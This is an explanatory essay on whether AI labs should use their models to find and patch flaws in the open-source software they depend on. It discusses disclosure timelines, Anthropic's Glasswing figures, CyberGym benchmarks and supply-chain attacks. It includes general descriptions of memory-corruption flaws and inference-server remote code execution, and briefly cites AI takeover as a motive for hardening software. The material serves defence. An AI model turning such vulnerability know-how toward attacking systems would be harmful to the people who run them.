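# Should AI Labs Use Their Own Models to Find and Fix Bugs in the Open-Source Software They Depend On?

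## The proposal and the terms it uses

Open-source software is software whose authors publish its source code, the text that programmers write, so that anyone may read, use and change it. Most companies build on it. Miles Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) cites an assessment that 70% of the code in commercial use comes from open-source libraries. The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also build on open-source software, and their models have become good at finding security flaws in it. The proposal is that the labs should use those models to find flaws in the open-source software they run, fix them, and give the fixes to the people who maintain the software.

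### From a volunteer to a lab's servers

Libpicture is an imaginary library. A library is a piece of code that does one job and that other programmers build into their own programs instead of writing it themselves. Libpicture opens image files by turning the bytes of a photograph into a grid of coloured dots. One person wrote it fifteen years ago and still looks after it in the evenings, unpaid. That person is its maintainer. Anyone may suggest a change, but only the maintainer (or, in a larger project, one of several) can accept it into the official version.

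Few people install libpicture on purpose. A popular image-editing toolkit uses it to open photographs, which makes libpicture a dependency of the toolkit, meaning software by other people that a program needs in order to work. When an engineer at a frontier lab picks the toolkit to shrink the pictures that users upload to the lab's chatbot, the lab also gets libpicture and probably dozens of other packages, since dependencies have dependencies of their own. The lab's software stack, which is everything it runs or builds on from the operating system to the application, now includes code written in the evenings by someone whose name nobody at the lab knows.

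Engineers call the original project upstream, and everyone who takes code from it, directly or through others, downstream. Here, downstream includes the toolkit team, the distributors who bundle thousands of open-source programs into a complete operating system, the lab, and the people who use the chatbot. The software supply chain is the whole route from the author, through registries (public download sites for code) and distributors, to the machines that run the program. A lab that corrects only its private copy of libpicture protects itself and its users, but has to make the correction again whenever it takes in a new version that lacks it. If the lab upstreams the correction, meaning it gets the maintainer to accept it into the original, everyone downstream who updates gets it too.

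There are many libraries like this. FreeType, which displays text, was already on more than a billion devices in 2016. A closer match for libpicture is libxml2, which reads XML, a common format for structured data. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes how companies and governments adopted the library over 25 years, while far fewer organisations saw any value in helping to sustain it.

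### Bugs, vulnerabilities and patches

Suppose libpicture shows some shades of green a little too dark. This is an ordinary bug that bothers only photographers. Now suppose libpicture also has a bug in how it handles memory. An image file begins with its width and height, and libpicture sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size. If the file contains more data than those dimensions imply, libpicture writes past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever the program stored next to it. A damaged photograph would probably crash the program, but someone who sends a file built to exploit the bug may be able to take control of the lab's server.

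The second bug is a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can use it to do something they should not be able to do. It is a buffer overflow, an old and common type that accounts for a large share of the entries on the public dashboard where Anthropic tracks the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software.

Which of the two sorts a bug belongs to depends partly on who is using the code. An overflow in libpicture matters much more in a service that accepts uploads from strangers than in a program that opens only its owner's pictures. Anthropic therefore counts some bugs as real even though maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for instance because the faulty code is not normally reachable or the project was never meant to withstand that kind of attack.

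When an AI model reads libpicture's code and flags the overflow, it has produced a candidate finding, which is a suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Triage means checking whether the flaw is real and whether it is new, judging how serious it is, and deciding what to deal with first. A patch is a change to the code meant to remove the bug. Here it might be a few lines that compare the amount of data with the space available and reject the file if the two do not match. A patch can miss part of the problem or break something that used to work.

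The flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The toolkit team, the distributors and the lab can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw and to look up whether their own copies have it. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a Claude model found CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Some repaired flaws never get a number because the maintainer ships the fix without announcing it as a security matter.

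A good patch protects the lab only after the maintainer accepts it, the toolkit team adopts the new libpicture, and the lab's engineers install the new toolkit. Anthropic's dashboard has a column for flaws "patched upstream", meaning that maintainers have released a fix, but Anthropic warns that the fix may not be widely installed.

### Coordinated disclosure

Whoever finds the overflow has to decide whom to tell. If they post it publicly, attackers will rush to use it before it is fixed, and the maintainer may write a bad fix in a hurry. If they tell only the maintainer and wait indefinitely, the flaw may remain for years, and someone else could find and exploit it. The guide *How to report a security issue in an open source project* (2025) presents the usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, as a compromise between these outcomes. The finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes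 only after the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. An embargo is the agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date.

The customary deadline is 90 days. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model text from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets this as the maximum. The best-known version is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's software and other people's. Under that policy, the recipient of a report had 90 days to release a patch. If the patch came in time, Project Zero waited until 30 days after its release to publish the details, so that people downstream could install it. If the maintainer of libpicture had released a patch on day 47, Project Zero would have published the details on day 77; if the patch had come on day 83, it would have published them on day 113. If there was no patch by day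 90, Project Zero published the details that day, though a recipient who was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

Project Zero followed that policy from 2021. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced its replacement in *Policy and Disclosure*, saying that AI had made the old timetable too slow. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the window will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving faster, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a window of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

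The 90-day convention underlies most of the record from 2025 and 2026, but it is falling out of use, and it never applied to everyone. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable and normally requires the maintainer's consent before publication. By contrast, Brockmeier reports that the maintainer of libxml2 refuses all embargoes.

### How the proposal developed

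Large companies were using their own computing power to test other people's open-source code well before language models could analyze it. On 1 December 2016, Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* introduced a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Fuzzing means automatically testing a program with large numbers of malformed inputs to see if it crashes. In one early case, the service caught a buffer overflow in FreeType a few hours after a code change introduced it. OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, who fixed the bug, and the service then confirmed the fix, all within a day. By the launch, OSS-Fuzz had found 150 bugs and was running about four trillion test cases a week. Google accepted projects that had many users or that mattered to the world's computing infrastructure, and gave them all a 90-day deadline.

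Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has since found tens of thousands of bugs. They also concede that when a fuzzer produces a crash, a person still has to work out the cause and write the patch, so the more bugs OSS-Fuzz found, the more work it made for maintainers. In July 2026 Google therefore connected the service to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind system that drafts and tests patches. For now, Google engineers review each patch before a maintainer sees it, and projects can opt out.

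A much larger version of the idea circulated among people worried about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems might seize control from humans. They reasoned that a takeover would be harder to attempt if the world's software were harder to break into. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* (niplav, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a plan for labs to use their internal systems, perhaps specialised ones, to submit patches for every findable vulnerability in the open-source software on which security depends. The plan would automate and vastly expand the kind of work done by Project Zero.

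On the whole, niplav favoured the plan but listed three open problems, starting with the mildest. Human maintainers would review the patches at human speed, and warily, because attackers might be submitting subtly harmful code at the same time. Some flaws lie partly or wholly in hardware, where software changes help little. And nobody had said who would pay the cost, which niplav very roughly estimated at $1.9 billion. Waiting for cheaper models would not help, niplav thought, because attackers would have them by then too. One commenter on the post doubted that the need was so great, saying that much open-source software was "pretty hardened already" and pointing to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which had 23 CVEs in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

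Operation Patchlight turned a similar idea into a policy proposal. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published it in August 2025 with the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. He starts from a market failure. An attacker who exploits a flaw in open-source code can make millions from a single ransomware attack and keeps all of it. But the benefit of fixing the flaw is divided among everyone who uses the code, and each user can hope that someone else will do the work. Brundage wants the US government to correct this with a programme with two pillars.

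He calls the first one "fix". AI companies would commit to giving the maintainers of key projects early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. In return, the government could offer inducements such as faster approval of data-centre sites. Many projects have nobody with the time to use this access, so government and philanthropy would also fund non-profit organisations to run the models over the most critical code and to pay people to choose the targets, inspect the findings and patches by hand, and approach the maintainers.

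The second pillar, "empower", is aimed at the organizations that use the software. Hospitals, power plants and similar organizations often leave known flaws unpatched because a single administrator or a small team cannot keep up. Brundage cites an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. Grants would pay for AI tools that help these people install patches and fix whatever the patches disrupt. Brundage asks for $2.4 billion over three years for the two pillars together, plus contributions from the AI companies.

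Both plans target the software that matters most to the world. The proposal that labs should secure their own dependencies starts from a shorter list, the software a lab actually runs. Its supporters can appeal to the lab's self-interest, whereas Brundage has to rely on public money and inducements. Most of the work is the same, though, because the lab uses the same libpicture as everyone else.

In 2026 the labs began doing part of this. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it described as underpinning much of the internet and "much of our own infrastructure", and it promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) programme, which began in June, sends security engineers equipped with its models to work alongside maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and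 knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities.

It is therefore largely settled that labs should do some of this work, but not how far they should go, what form the work should take, or who should bear the burden. The form is already in dispute. In a pilot by Microsoft and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, staff cut thousands of AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

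### The argument in eight premises

The conclusion is that frontier labs should use their own models to find and fix vulnerabilities in the open-source software they depend on, and should contribute the fixes upstream. Premise 1 gives the motive. Premises 2 to 6 cover the steps from finding a single flaw to installing the fix on every machine that needs it, and premises 7 and 8 concern the effort as a whole.

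1. Frontier labs depend on open-source software that other people maintain, and they have reasons of their own to secure it.
2. The labs' models find real vulnerabilities in that software.
3. The models can write patches that remove those vulnerabilities and break nothing else.
4. Maintainers can take in the reports and patches, and are willing to.
5. A vulnerability stays secret from attackers until a fix is available.
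6. The fix reaches the people who run the software before attackers can make use of the flaw.
7. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities in this way helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
8. The labs are the right organisations to do this work and to pay for it.

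## Which software counts as a lab's own stack

The ChatGPT outage of March 2023 is an early example of the dependence that premise 1 describes. OpenAI kept user information in Redis, an open-source system for storing frequently needed data, and connected to it through a library called redis-py. *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to how this library reused connections. If ChatGPT cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up, even if that request came from another user. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data matched the type the new request expected, and ChatGPT displayed it.

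A bug in Redis code let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, and last four credit card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during one nine-hour window. OpenAI had triggered the bug with a change to its own server that caused a spike in cancelled requests. It sent a patch to the Redis maintainers, who released a fix. OpenAI also said it could not have scaled ChatGPT without Redis.

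Labs do depend on open-source software, and a flaw in it can hurt them even without an attacker. It is less clear how much software the premise covers. A lab writes some code itself, such as the page where users upload pictures to its chatbot, and can change that code at will. It also runs code it does not control, such as libpicture. A third group is the open-source software that the rest of the world depends on, some of which the lab never uses.

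A lab protects itself when it fixes bugs in its own code or in a dependency, though it shares the dependency with every other user. If it doesn't run the software at all, fixing it is a public service, and the lab needs another reason to act, such as worry about what attackers will do with models like its own.

### The lab's own code

Several companies report using AI on their own code. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) calls Claude "extremely effective" at securing the company's systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* (October 2025) describes an agent that had been running continuously over OpenAI's internal codebases for months. Google uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own infrastructure, according to Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI*. Meta (2026) has a system that proposes, checks and submits security patches across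 millions of lines of its code. Some of these accounts also advertise products, but there is little reason to doubt them because companies have an obvious incentive to secure their own code.

Vulnerabilities get fixed much faster when the people fixing them control the code. At the end of April 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and drafts fixes, to its business customers. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities through the tool. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that the businesses were fixing their own code. Inside a company, the people who read a finding can usually get the fix approved and installed without asking anyone outside. Anthropic's *Claude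 Security is now in public beta* (2026) mentions several teams that went from scan to applied patch in a single sitting. An open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and then wait for a volunteer.

The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not break the 2,100 down by severity, or give the number of companies involved or the number of flaws they found but left unfixed. The figure supports the claim that control speeds up repair, but not any estimate of how much.

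A lab that doesn't control a library can still change the code around it. After the redis-py leak, OpenAI added checks that data returned by Redis belonged to the user who requested it. Meta wraps potentially unsafe parts of Google's Android operating system in frameworks that make the safe option the easiest one for its engineers. Such measures can work quickly, but they don't protect anyone else who uses the same software.

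### The open-source code it depends on

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they scan software they depend on. Anthropic did not say how much of its infrastructure lies outside the projects it had scanned by May 2026, and its promise to scan the packages it adopts applies only to the future. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Codex Security now in research preview* describes scanning "the open-source repositories we rely on most" and passing high-impact findings to the maintainers. By then the work had led to 14 CVEs, and OpenAI had reported critical flaws to projects such as the remote login tool OpenSSH and the programming language PHP.

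Outsiders cannot check either statement without knowing what software each lab runs. Google describes working with open-source maintainers to find and fix bugs, but does not link this work to the packages it uses. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have publicly committed to scanning its own dependencies.

Some of the most sensitive dependencies are specific to AI, such as inference servers, which load a trained model and answer requests with it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes critical flaws in inference software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The flaws let an outsider run commands on the machine (remote code execution). The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces them to Meta's Llama framework and an unsafe way of turning incoming messages into program objects. The flaw spread when developers copied files from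 one project into another, sometimes line for line.

Copied code complicates any definition of a stack. It doesn't appear in the list of packages that a program installs, so a lab that relies only on that list will miss it, though a model that reads the code might find it. Fixing the original file also doesn't fix the copies.

*Here is a GIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to keep users' data separate inside model-serving systems, cites other published cases of remote code execution in vLLM, Nvidia's Triton server and TorchServe, a server for models built with the PyTorch toolkit.

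An inference server must hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and it processes what users type. Someone who took control of one could probably copy both, unless the lab had other barriers in place. This conclusion is based on how such systems work, and the labs disclose little about which serving software they run.

OpenAI's published incidents were less severe. On 31 March 2026, an automated job that signs its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used library. The job had access to the certificate that identifies an application as OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). In May, malware in another open-source library reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited set of credentials from internal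 code repositories, and that some of those repositories held signing certificates. OpenAI replaced its certificates after each incident and told Mac users to update. It found no evidence in either case that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property.

Both incidents show how much a lab can lose through a dependency, but they are weak evidence for the proposal. The attackers planted the harmful code, so fixing ordinary bugs would not have stopped them. OpenAI's remedies included restricting the signing job's downloads to exact versions and making its systems wait before accepting newly released packages.

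### The open-source code the world depends on

Labs give different reasons when they work on software regardless of whether they use it. OpenAI presented its plan to scan selected non-commercial projects for free as "giving back" after decades of benefiting from open research. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) justifies Patch the Planet by citing the products, public services and critical infrastructure that run on open-source code. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, but did not present them as fixes to Google's own dependencies.

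One patch can serve several of these purposes. Python, in which much AI software is written, was among the first projects to join Patch the Planet. The maintainers of vLLM use OpenAI's scanning tool, so a fix OpenAI helps produce also protects any competitor that runs vLLM. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic. Anthropic's security chief, Vitaly Gudanets, said at the time that AI is "built on decades of open source infrastructure". He was describing a shared resource, and that description fits most of the widely used projects that labs have named.

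A lab that scans software to protect itself will start with what its own servers run, and may never get to the software in a hospital or a water plant. Premise 1 therefore supports a narrower programme than Brundage's or niplav's.

A lab can also buy a dependency. In December 2025, Anthropic acquired Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is built on Bun, and Bun explained the motive in its announcement: "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." Anthropic's own staff can now repair Bun. Any repairs they make would also help many others, because Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source and people downloaded it more than seven million times in October 2025.

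Ownership also lets a lab get new versions early. In July 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) found that Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, which was available to the public only as a preview. The latest regular release was 1.3.14, from May.

### Where the stack ends

Suppose the lab's upload page uses the image toolkit, which uses libpicture, which uses a decompression library, which uses a small library for detecting damaged data. Nobody at the lab chose that last library, but it runs inside the same program as the upload page, normally with the same access to memory and files. A flaw in it can do as much harm as a flaw in code the lab wrote, so it belongs to the stack for the purpose of self-protection.

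The Axios attack worked through a layer of this kind. *OpenAI Revokes macOS Certificate After Axios Supply Chain Attack* reports that the harmful code was in a hidden dependency the attackers had added to Axios. Anthropic has promised to scan the packages it adopts, but it's unclear whether that includes the three libraries beneath the toolkit when an engineer adopts it. If the promise covers only the toolkit itself, it leaves out most of the code that comes with the toolkit.

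If a lab installs a component but never runs it, the lab can consider removing it instead of fixing it. Google Cloud advises companies to ask whether they can retire old or little-used components before scanning them. Deleting a library usually takes less work than repairing it, and it also removes flaws that nobody has found yet. If the lab needs the library but not the faulty part, it can check whether its program ever reaches that part, as OpenAI's Codex Security tries to do. If the program never does, the lab has little reason of its own to fix the flaw, but reporting it to the maintainer would help other users whose programs may reach the faulty code.

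However, labs should be careful when deciding that a piece of software never runs. The job that downloaded Axios helped prepare applications for release, so a list of the software on OpenAI's public servers could easily have left it out, even though the job had access to a valuable certificate. To protect itself, a lab has to cover the tools that build and sign its software as well as the servers that users reach.

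### Keeping a fix private

A lab that finds the overflow in libpicture could patch its own copy and tell nobody. This avoids the embargo and the wait for the maintainer. The original project may sometimes leave a lab little alternative. In April 2026, Bun's developers were using their own fork (a separately maintained version) of the programming language Zig, with a change that made Bun compile four times faster. Willison (2026) quotes them as having no plans to submit it to Zig, because Zig bans contributions written by language models. A Zig contributor replied that the project would have refused the change anyway, for technical reasons. The ban would also apply to a security patch written by Claude.

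Private changes to open-source software need upkeep. Meta runs FFmpeg, an open-source video-processing tool, tens of billions of times a day, and for years it kept a fork with features that the original lacked. The original kept gaining support for new formats and becoming more reliable, so Meta had to support both. Moving its own changes onto newer versions also risked breaking something. Meta eventually worked with FFmpeg's developers to add the missing features to the original, and retired the fork. It still keeps some patches private, including those for a video chip that only Meta has, because FFmpeg's developers could not test them.

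Meta's *Escaping the Fork* (2026) describes a similar case with WebRTC, which carries live audio and video, and reports that moving back to the original improved security. A lab with a private fork of libpicture would have its own fix for the overflow but might miss the maintainer's fix for the next flaw.

*The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) summarises a survey in which 567 organisations estimated these costs. They kept an average of 86 private forks, and each fork took about 60 hours of work per release cycle. The Linux Foundation (2026), which ran the survey, puts the average organisation's total at $258,000 per cycle, or $50 an hour. At that rate, the 11,152 hours reported for organisations with more than 5,000 employees would cost about $560,000.

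These are respondents' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation exists to promote open source. Even if they are accurate, the sums are too small to decide the matter for a frontier lab, whose models could probably do much of the work. A lab with hundreds of flaws to report may care more that 66% of the organisations said maintainers respond faster to security reports from contributors.

Keeping a fix private is worse for libpicture's other users than for the lab, because it leaves them exposed to a flaw that the lab knows about and that another company's model, or an attacker's, may find next. Some of them may be the lab's suppliers or business partners, and a break-in at one of these companies could expose data belonging to the lab or its users. So even a purely self-interested lab has some reason to send the fix upstream, though less than it had to patch its own copy.

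## Finding a vulnerability and confirming that it is real

A lab that decides to secure libpicture still has to find the overflow. Premise 2 is that its models can do this. The labs support this premise mostly by citing large numbers of vulnerabilities found, but these numbers depend a good deal on what each lab chooses to count.

Suppose a lab's model scans libpicture and produces 20 candidate findings, and engineers check them all. Four are false positives, where the model misread safe code. The other 16 are true positives, where the fault is real. Five of the 16 are duplicates that describe the same overflow as another finding, leaving 11 separate flaws. Someone else had already reported two of those, so nine are new. The maintainer accepts that all nine are real but won't fix three, because they affect only a test program that users never run. The model rated four of the remaining six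 as high or critical in severity, a judgement of how much harm an attacker could do and how easily, but the maintainer agrees with just one of those four ratings.

The lab could truthfully announce 20 candidates, 16 true positives, 11 flaws, nine new flaws, six that the maintainer will fix, or one serious flaw. It could also announce a true-positive rate of 80%, but that figure doesn't reflect duplicates, severity or the maintainer's plans.

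Many crashes can yield only a few new vulnerabilities. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on old flaws and collected 759 inputs that crashed programs even after the maintainers had fixed the flaw in question. Only 35 of those inputs still crashed the newest version. They exposed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

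### Project Glasswing

The largest published counts come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 around Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because its skills would also help attackers. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other companies built similar models. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

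The partners scan their own software. Anthropic says that after a month, about 50 of them had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's dashboard instead covers its own scans of open-source projects.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's team used the model to search for vulnerabilities. The model reads a project's source code for possible flaws and runs the program to test them. If it finds something, it writes a report with a demonstration, and another copy of the model filters out trivial problems. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The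 model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that years of heavy fuzzing had missed, though Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produces as a candidate. Some candidates therefore come with a crash that anyone can reproduce, and others are only an argument about the code. The table shows how many candidates Anthropic had and how many of them its outside security firms had reviewed. The May review figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

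| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |

### What the true-positive rate counts

Six security research firms do the triage for Anthropic. They reproduce each problem and, if it is real, write the report for the maintainer. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm judges the bug to be real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. It does this because it learns what a maintainer will do only after sending the report. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

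So the 94.2% is good evidence that the model rarely imagines faults, but it doesn't show how many new flaws need fixing. Duplicates alone can change the totals noticeably. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of findings reported to maintainers after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by November. It sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers rather than through a firm, and some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

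### Why the rate may not hold for the rest

The 94.2% may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives the firms the most severe findings first rather than a random sample.

The May figures show that the firms mostly reviewed candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The model had given 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates one of those ratings. Anthropic reports that the firms, or in a few cases its own staff, had assessed 1,752 of these (28%), and that 90.6% of those assessed were real. The firms had reviewed only about 1,900 candidates of any severity, so they can have looked at little more than 150, or about 1%, of the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low.

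If 90.6% of all the candidates were real, Mythos Preview would have found about 20,900 real bugs. If 90.6% of the severe candidates but only half of the others were real, the total would be about 14,000. The reviews published by May gave little basis for choosing between these estimates.

Anthropic's own projection was more careful. After review, 62.4% of the 1,752 candidates had kept a high or critical rating, and Anthropic applied this share to the 6,202 to estimate nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This excludes candidates with lower ratings, but still assumes that the 4,450 unassessed severe candidates would keep their ratings at the same rate. Echo, a software supply chain company, warns that the firms may have received the best candidates, according to Help Net Security.

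There is some evidence against a steep drop in quality. If the May counts carried over unchanged, the firms reviewed 4,476 more candidates by November and confirmed about 96% of them, a higher rate than before. But Anthropic kept adding candidates, some from other models, and these may have been better than the ones left over from May. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred unreviewed candidates would settle the question, and Anthropic has not published such a review.

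### Severity

The model is much better at telling whether a bug is real than at telling how serious it is. In April, though, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. They suggested that, if this held, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The 62.4% figure from six weeks later measures something slightly different, but it is hard to reconcile with the 89% if the 198 reports were typical.

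Maintainers can be even harsher. Echo compiled 27 findings with published CVEs. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' own assessments. The model rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long sequences of tasks, as critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, which stores data, as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. The sample is small and Echo sells security products, but the disagreements plausibly arise because source code often doesn't show how people set up and use the software.

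This is less of a problem for a lab that scans its own dependencies. The lab knows whether its copy of libpicture opens files from strangers, so it can correct the model's rating for its own use, though it knows much less about everyone else's copies.

### What CyberGym measures

In a benchmark, the examiner already knows where the flaw is, so no unreviewed candidates pile up. CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz and since repaired. The model gets the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words on its type, cause and rough location. To pass, it must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

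Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score in the main 2025 comparison, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22% on a smaller set of tasks when it could reason at length. Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 74%, and the best systems of 2026 have passed 85%. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. The security company depthfirst agrees, and warns in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a gap between 90% and 95% may only reflect tuning to the test.

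A high score shows that a model can take a vague description of a flaw, trace it to the faulty code and prove that the flaw is real. This is a large part of triage, and it took human experts about five hours per flaw in a study that Wang and colleagues cite. A high score doesn't show that the model would have found the flaw without the description. In CyberGym, the older model GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one.

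*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the harder version, with 920 old flaws from 139 projects and no descriptions of them. Most runs had limits of 90 minutes and $10. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caused some crash in 40% to 68% of the tasks, but found and fixed the known flaw in only 16% to 26%. Shi and colleagues also count repairs of other flaws as successes, since old code often contains several. The lower figures should still concern a lab, because a model can find a real bug in libpicture and miss the one that an attacker will use.

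Models may also have memorized old flaws from their training data. Both teams compared results on flaws published before and after the models' training cutoffs and found no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, and a test with only 142 later flaws could easily miss a moderate effect. Vals AI now runs a similar benchmark using flaws collected after CyberGym's. Anthropic's researchers turned to unknown flaws partly because these can't have appeared in the training data.

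Both CyberGym benchmarks mainly cover memory errors, like libpicture's overflow, in C and C++ programs. Tools called sanitizers stop a program when it misuses memory, so they can confirm these errors automatically. They can't confirm that a login page lets in the wrong person.

### Evidence from outside the labs

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record up to November 2026. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the universities of Grenoble and Maryland, used AI agents to sort more than 50,000 sources, then checked each step of the resulting timeline by hand. They used benchmarks only as supporting evidence and measured what share of the flaws reported in real software were real. They chose this measure because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed.

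By that standard, several systems unconnected with Anthropic also do well. In June 2025, an agent called XBOW had 886 closed reports, and the companies that received them had judged 72% to be genuine. By May 2026, a security firm had confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, an agent that anyone can buy. In October, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, was tested on one company's code, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI agents can now find and confirm vulnerabilities without human help about as accurately as experts.

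The survey gives Mythos Preview its top grade, which is for finding flaws in code that experts had already examined for years. This adds less than it seems to, because the grade rests on Anthropic's 90.6% figure, which comes from firms that Anthropic engaged.

The survey also found that the share of valid reports ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL. Anyone could send curl a report, and many people evidently sent chatbot output without checking it. wolfSSL published its figure in a post about Anthropic's open-source work. Much of the difference probably comes from how the model's findings are checked before they are sent to maintainers.

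Even a strong model with a careful process may find little in code that others have already searched. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg, who leads curl, writes that Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the project. After a few hours, curl's security team had concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more than the AI tools curl had used before. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that curl nevertheless signed up in October for regular scans by Anthropic.

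Epoch AI also doubts that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 major organisations published 262% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks the clearer gain is fewer false positives, which saves people's time. This doubt doesn't affect Premise 2, which requires only that the models find real vulnerabilities. If older models are nearly as good, a lab could do much of the work with models it already sells.

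### Can outsiders check the claims?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that Anthropic reported so many vulnerabilities and so few patches. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. In a hostile blog post, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin complained that the 244-page document published with the model in April contained no count of new flaws, no list of CVEs and no breakdown by severity.

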